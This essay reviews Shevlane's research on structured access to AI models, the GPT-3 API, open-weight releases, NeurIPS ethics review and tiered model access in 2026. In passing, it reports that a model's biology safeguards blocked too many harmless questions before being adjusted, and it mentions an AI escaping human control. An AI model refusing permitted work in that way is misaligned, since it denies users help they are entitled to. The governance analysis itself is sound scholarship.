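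Shevlane's case for cloud services rests on a distinction between software as information and software as a tool. Anyone who has a file can copy it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer also cannot hand over only the harmless part, because the same weights produce both good and bad results. Microsoft tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive remarks. It published the model without the code for getting text out of it, so people either could not use it or found substitute code online and could use it however they liked. If the model runs on a remote server, the developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. Developers can also protect a model on a user's own machine, for example by adding weights that ruin its performance if anyone alters them, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. He would keep it for cases like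 self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection.

### Access for outside researchers

The API let OpenAI give researchers access to GPT-3 without trusting them with the weights. Within months of the launch, more than 15 universities were using GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme, compared with four partners for GPT-2. Researchers tested how truthful the model was, documented its bias against Muslims and studied why some prompts work better than others. One group used its free access so heavily that it briefly became the third-biggest user.

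This gave more people access, but they could not inspect GPT-3 as deeply as an open model. Researchers could not see the weights, the training data, versions saved partway through training, or the activations, which are the signals inside the network as it processes text. An academic whom Shevlane calls Jan argued that without the data nobody could tell whether an impressive answer was new or came from somewhere on the internet. Leahy's group, working on its own models, found that the second-to-last layer carried the most information about meaning and that much of it was lost in the last layer. The group could not have discovered this through OpenAI's API.

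Shevlane thinks interfaces could provide much of this. A researcher might send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post about the proposal, Shevlane suggested that labs could also offer versions from earlier in training and give researchers special logins. He leaves open how much a lab can reveal before someone can copy the model. Robin answered that researchers still had plenty to learn from small open models. That is reasonable for basic science, but a small model is a poor substitute when an auditor wants to know about a particular one.

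Later work supports both Shevlane's idea and the complaint about how labs have carried it out. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed what outside examiners need, including model internals, older versions and the base model (the model before its maker trains it to behave like an assistant). It noted that a lab can offer the base model through an API without releasing its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still judged the existing APIs too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation. *Beyond Release* (2025) added that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often requires the weights. It also noted that a lab which picks its experts in advance may miss contributions nobody foresaw.

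*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) holds that an evaluator needs access to the model, information about it and enough time. Many current programmes address the simpler problem of letting more people use a model. *After the Award* (2026) lists researcher access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with several schemes that hand out credits, such as one at the University of Toronto for using Anthropic's Claude. Credits don't give anyone deeper access to the model.

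### Who decides

Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access gives AI companies a great deal of power. They would decide who can use the technology and for what, while having a commercial interest in selling it.

Shevlane replies that somebody else could make these decisions, such as a regulator or an independent body that hosts many developers' models, and that rules are easier to enforce when there is one place to enforce them. He also questions whether giving everyone a model spreads power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they get no say over how anyone else uses it. Some technologies also mostly help those who already have power. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones making arrests. Similarly, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss.

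The handcuffs argument works well for surveillance. It seems weaker for a model that writes and programs, because such a model can be very useful to people with no authority over anyone. The reply about regulators was also a promise about the future, since OpenAI was making its own rules when Shevlane wrote. Cameron agreed that small companies shouldn't make such decisions, but said OpenAI had to because nobody else was making them.

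### What happened to the barrier

The first half of the strategy stopped working soon after Shevlane finished his draft. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. The largest version was not free to download at first, and according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Meta ran a structured access programme for researchers in universities, government and civil society. In July BigScience, a collaboration organised by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, for anyone to download. The barrier had therefore lasted about two years from the GPT-3 paper, longer than the "a year, at best" that Cameron had predicted.

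*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the weights of a newer Meta model began to spread without permission in 2023, and that Meta tried to have them taken down. A few months later, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, as an open download. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China followed with their own open models. Since 2023, the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones.

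Robin expected the moat to widen as training costs rose from millions of dollars towards billions, because nobody could then get enough compute as a favour from a cloud company. The prediction was sensible for hobbyists and universities, but it left out rich companies that would pay for the training and then give the model away.

Recent measurements put open models close behind closed ones, though the gap depends on what is measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and says the gap has since narrowed. In *Archi* (2026), a test of AI assistants for a particle physics experiment, the best open model fell short of GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which had come out about four months earlier. On cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language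 models* (2026) found that the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5 per cent higher than the open GLM-5.1, at 5.5 times the cost. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which covers cyber-defence tasks such as writing rules to detect an attack, the best open and closed models always scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are narrow tests, and some of the cyber-defence scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference between the models. Harder tasks may well show a larger gap. Still, a lead of several months to a couple of years is about what OpenAI had with GPT-3. A developer can use that time to learn how people misuse a model and to prepare defences, but should assume that something similar will eventually be available without any controls.

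### Tiered access in 2026

Developers have meanwhile made the second half of the strategy much more elaborate. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

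When Fable's safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model usually answers it instead, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. Shevlane admired the GPT-3 API for this kind of separation between uses, which Anthropic now applies to individual questions as well as whole products.

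Later models also have controls on copying. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had set up the earlier Fable 5 to detect distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk, typically to train another model. The rules have also changed quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had first restricted a model of this class to a handful of organisations, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and released a public version less than three months later. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards because they were blocking too many harmless questions, much as the AI Dungeon filter did.

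Verification gives an approved laboratory answers that other customers can't get, but it doesn't let the laboratory inspect the model's internals. Tiering can also make outside study harder. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that turns text into text by a hidden procedure, which may involve more than one language model. A researcher trying to measure what Fable 5.2 knows about biology could end up measuring Opus 5, the older model that answers flagged questions.

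## Conference ethics review and the limits of self-government in science

OpenAI could set rules for GPT-3 because it ran the model on its own servers. Conference organisers don't own the work they review, but they decide what to accept, and researchers' careers depend on those decisions. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS began to use this influence to make authors think about the harm their work could cause.

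### How NeurIPS reviewed ethics

The idea came from Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained in 2018 that computer scientists wrote about the benefits of their research and ignored harms such as threats to democracy, privacy and jobs. They suggested that peer reviewers could make authors discuss these harms. The NeurIPS organisers also had a more immediate problem, because critics on Twitter had attacked some papers from the 2019 conference. One paper was about generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher called it transphobic.

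For 2020, the conference required authors to add a broader impact statement on the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Technical reviewers, or the area chair who oversaw them, could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers, whose advice could lead the conference to reject it. Flagged papers went to ethics review only if they seemed likely to be accepted on scientific merit. The ethics reviewers considered thirteen papers, and the conference rejected four of them. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

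The rules confused people. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) pointed out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers told authors a statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. According to Shevlane, the idea was that a thoughtful statement could save a paper that otherwise looked troubling.

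In 2021 the organisers dropped the separate statement, recruited 105 ethics reviewers and let them look at any flagged paper. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors revise them. They described the process as educational. Shevlane took notes on the reviews of 14 papers and found that authors could often satisfy the reviewers by changing the text. One paper showed how to identify people from the way they play chess, and implied that the method would work on other behaviour, such as writing. After the ethics reviewers raised concerns, the authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying the danger, which was enough to get the paper accepted.

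### Why the review stayed narrow

Shevlane blames the conference system on which the organisers had to build, and finds four weaknesses in it.

Reviewers judge one paper at a time, but AI affects society through techniques that accumulate over many years. Backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, dates from a 1986 paper, and every application of deep learning now relies on it. No reviewer in 1986 could have listed those applications. Most NeurIPS papers are also about general methods, and fewer than a fifth of those at the 2019 conference were about applications. The focus on single papers can exclude larger concerns altogether. A paper submitted to ICLR in 2022 originally said that its work was relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that such a system might escape human control. After a reviewer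 asked for the specific implications of the paper itself, the authors replaced the passage with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact.

Authors also have good reason to be bland. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal said that nobody wants to have a paper rejected over a reviewer's ethical opinions, so authors stick to safe subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Several interviewees suspected that lawyers and publicity staff checked company researchers' statements in case journalists looked for embarrassing admissions.

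Rejecting papers is too drastic a measure for organisers to use often. Shevlane asked an AI safety researcher, Charlie, whether the most dangerous papers would often be the best ones, since the best papers add most to what AI can do. Charlie roughly agreed. OpenAI, for example, had worried about publishing its GPT-3 paper, which won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS. A conference that turned away its best papers would soon lose its authors.

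Organisers can be much stricter when the rule is simple. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, made ethics sections mandatory for 2025. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), this led to a rejection rate of over 20 per cent in the first cycle, mainly because authors had left the section out. A missing section is easy to spot, but organisers would find it much harder to defend rejecting a fifth of all papers because of what the research might lead to.

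The last weakness is the gap between research and its applications. Authors seldom know who is using their methods, and they have no right to stop those users. They can add a warning, as one team had to do in a paper on reconstructing MRI scans, but a developer can ignore it. Reviewers therefore drifted towards matters that authors could control. When another team improved a vision system by also training it on brain scans from monkeys, the ethics reviewers asked for more detail on how the team had treated the monkeys.

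### What the statements and flags changed

Shevlane acknowledges that the process might slowly change how researchers think, but he did not try to measure this effect. Others have since studied what authors wrote and what they did afterwards.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read the 2020 statements in random order until new ones added little, stopping after 300. Efficiency came up in 30 per cent of them, bias and fairness in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and others described a technical improvement without explaining how it would affect anyone. This supports the complaint about blandness, although Khal's examples fit less well, since only 10 per cent of the statements covered the environment and 6 per cent covered work. (Khal worked on training algorithms, where saving energy is an obvious thing to mention.)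 The study also casts some doubt on the exemption for theory. In 9 per cent of the statements, researchers said their work was too theoretical to have such consequences, but in another 10 per cent, researchers doing theoretical work named some.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covered all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words, and the GPT-3 paper had the longest, at 4,337. About 10 per cent of authors in effect declined to write one. Authors used more positive words than negative ones, though the researchers called counting such words a crude measure. Ashurst had written a guide to the statements with Shevlane and others, and the team thanked Shevlane for his input, so the study is less independent than the one by Nanayakkara and colleagues.

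The best evidence on whether review changes research comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared elsewhere after being rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Of these, 217 showed no visible response to the concern, and 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had new methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from data or adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

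The study does not cover projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, or papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had more influence. Some flags may have been mistaken, since usually only one reviewer per paper raised the concern. Even so, the result fits Shevlane's account closely. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors should have to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences should hold an ethics review before the experiments are finished.

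NeurIPS (2026) now requires a checklist, and authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises this checklist as long, tedious and invisible to readers. The conference's code of ethics goes further than its early rules did, barring research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal and saying authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the process is not punitive and that it invited authors to revise and resubmit papers it had rejected in this way.

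### The case researchers made against restraint

Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed objected to holding work back, usually with GPT-2 in mind. Heydan, the most senior researcher at a large company lab, argued that knowledge is beneficial on the whole and could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane answers that a trained model is a tool as well as a finding. People can use one without understanding it, and researchers admit they can seldom interpret the numbers inside. He also asked several interviewees what share of AI research could help with surveillance. One said all of it, in principle, and another said probably more than half.

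This answers Heydan, but a more careful version of the argument is that outsiders have to experiment with a model before anyone knows what it can do. Alexis, a PhD student at Berkeley, made this point and then laughed at the problem with it, which is that everyone would already have the model by the time they discovered it was dangerous.

Other interviewees said that society decides what a technology does, so governments should deal with misuse. One professor pointed out that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and denied that a bomb is any more suited to harm. Shevlane calls this a convenient belief for people who build technology, which is fair but does not show that the belief is false. He has a better answer in the costs of building and adapting models. Salesforce's researchers argued that labs should not be the focus of governance because other people adapt models after release.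 They put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000, several times Shevlane's own estimate, and the cost of adapting Google's BERT to a reading test at $3. Robin, at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that if a model is expensive to build and almost free to adapt, the lab that builds it has a rare chance to set conditions and loses that chance by posting the weights.

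The remaining objection was that OpenAI had damaged public trust by briefing journalists about GPT-2. Researchers feared that excitement would lead to disappointment and an "AI winter", a period when funding falls sharply. Shevlane replies that researchers were already managing public opinion, since they were happy to tell people to distrust faulty systems but not to tell them that rapid progress was itself a danger. OpenAI also wanted to warn governments and disinformation specialists, who could hardly prepare for something they had not heard of. The objection is still reasonable, because people may be less willing to listen to a lab that has raised an alarm and then reported no strong evidence of misuse, as OpenAI did.

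### How Salesforce consulted "society"

When Salesforce released CTRL, its rival to GPT-2, its researchers wrote that they had sought outside review instead of relying on "self-governance". They had consulted the Partnership on AI, whose partners include many non-profit groups, and said that its experts drew on values from across society.

A member of the Partnership's staff gave Shevlane a less impressive account. Salesforce had dealt only with the Partnership's internal staff, who had no procedure for involving the partner organisations and did not recommend releasing the model. The staff supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, in a year's time, regret publishing. Salesforce's researchers answered them privately with the company's ethics team and sent back a summary of their conclusions. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce told him they were confidential.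 The Partnership's staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they worried that the draft paper did not make clear who had taken part.

The questions may well have helped the researchers think. But nobody outside Salesforce had a say in the decision, and the public could not check the reasoning. OpenAI also made its own decision about GPT-2, but it did not present its conversations with experts as a form of public consent.

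### Why ideas are harder to hold back than models

OpenAI could let people use GPT-3 without giving them the model, but nobody has found a way to let people use an idea without revealing it to them. Delaying the GPT-3 paper only kept its methods private for some months, and after publication, OpenAI had no influence over who used them or for what.

In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists devised a scheme to keep research on nuclear fission secret while still meeting scientists' need to publish. Scientists would send their papers to the *Physical Review*, which would hold them back but record the date so that the authors could claim credit later. The scheme collapsed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

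A company has more power over its own researchers than a conference has. One of Shevlane's interviewees imagined a manager saying, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do." Companies have since used this power to protect their competitive position. In April 2025, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such delays can also slow the spread of dangerous methods, but a company that chooses papers by their commercial value may hold back useful safety research and publish something harmful that its rivals already know.

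### What the three attempts had in common

In the concluding chapter, Shevlane compares the three attempts as knowledge-control regimes. In each, people combined an existing source of power with information about risk to decide what to share.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Conference review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent misuse | Prevent misuse | Make researchers more responsible |
| Source of control | A lead over other labs | A lead over other labs, and the interface | Peer review |
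| What people decided | When to release each size of model | Which applications to allow | Which revisions to ask for |
| Information about risk | Indirect monitoring and outside studies | Direct monitoring and outside studies | Authors' reflections and ethics reviewers' expertise |

Conference review covered the most research because it applied to papers from many labs, but it gave the organisers the least control over what happened next. They also had no way to collect evidence about a paper's effects, so they had to rely on authors to imagine them.

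Shevlane argues that such arrangements have a "distorting effect", because people come to neglect the risks the rules leave out. In 2021, for example, the NeurIPS organisers searched for papers on surveillance that reviewers had failed to flag. A keyword search finds papers that mention surveillance but misses a general advance in computer vision that would be far more useful to a police state. Similarly, some people at OpenAI feared that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the rules for GPT-2's staged release dealt with fake text. None of the three attempts seriously addressed the gradual build-up of capabilities across the field, which Shevlane suspects may be the greatest danger.

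The reviews are good evidence that conference rules steered reviewers towards wording and research ethics. Shevlane has less evidence that the rules changed the wider conversation. Researchers still argued about catastrophe at workshops and on Twitter.

### Whether science is the right home for advanced AI

Shevlane doubts that an academic field is the right place to develop AI if the gravest fears about it are correct. Scientists publish each advance as they make it, so when one lab builds AGI, every company and country with enough compute will be about one paper behind. The first lab may have a plan for using the system safely, but it will have to hope that everyone else has one too.

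Shevlane sketches an alternative, though without much confidence. Companies would keep their methods as trade secrets and sell access to models, much as firms already combine research with product development in chip design and pharmaceuticals. They could even let customers train new models through an interface that hid the method. Governments would set safety standards and decide which capabilities companies could offer. Academics would stop trying to build more capable systems and instead study how existing ones work, using deep access that the law could require companies to provide.

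Shevlane concedes that companies may not build AI safely and that governments may not regulate them well. His evidence gives further grounds for doubt. Google's cloud business helped people copy GPT-2, Salesforce kept its reasoning confidential, and OpenAI never published a breakdown of how people used GPT-3. Trade secrecy, which protects a company's methods from rivals, would also hide its mistakes from critics, and academics would need the cooperation of the firms they were supposed to scrutinise. The arrangement would also add to the power that structured access gives AI companies. It would not guarantee containment either, since any company can give its models away, as Meta did. The proposal seems to depend mostly on regulators, whom Shevlane discusses least. Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2, thought coordination was hopeless and preferred to look for cheap technical ways to make AI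 safe, much as engineers had responded to climate change by making better solar panels.

Governments stayed out of all three attempts. The European Union has since regulated companies rather than research, largely as Shevlane expected. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers cover the models themselves as well as the products built with them, which is more than Shevlane expected of the law when he wrote. But the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and the Commission can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
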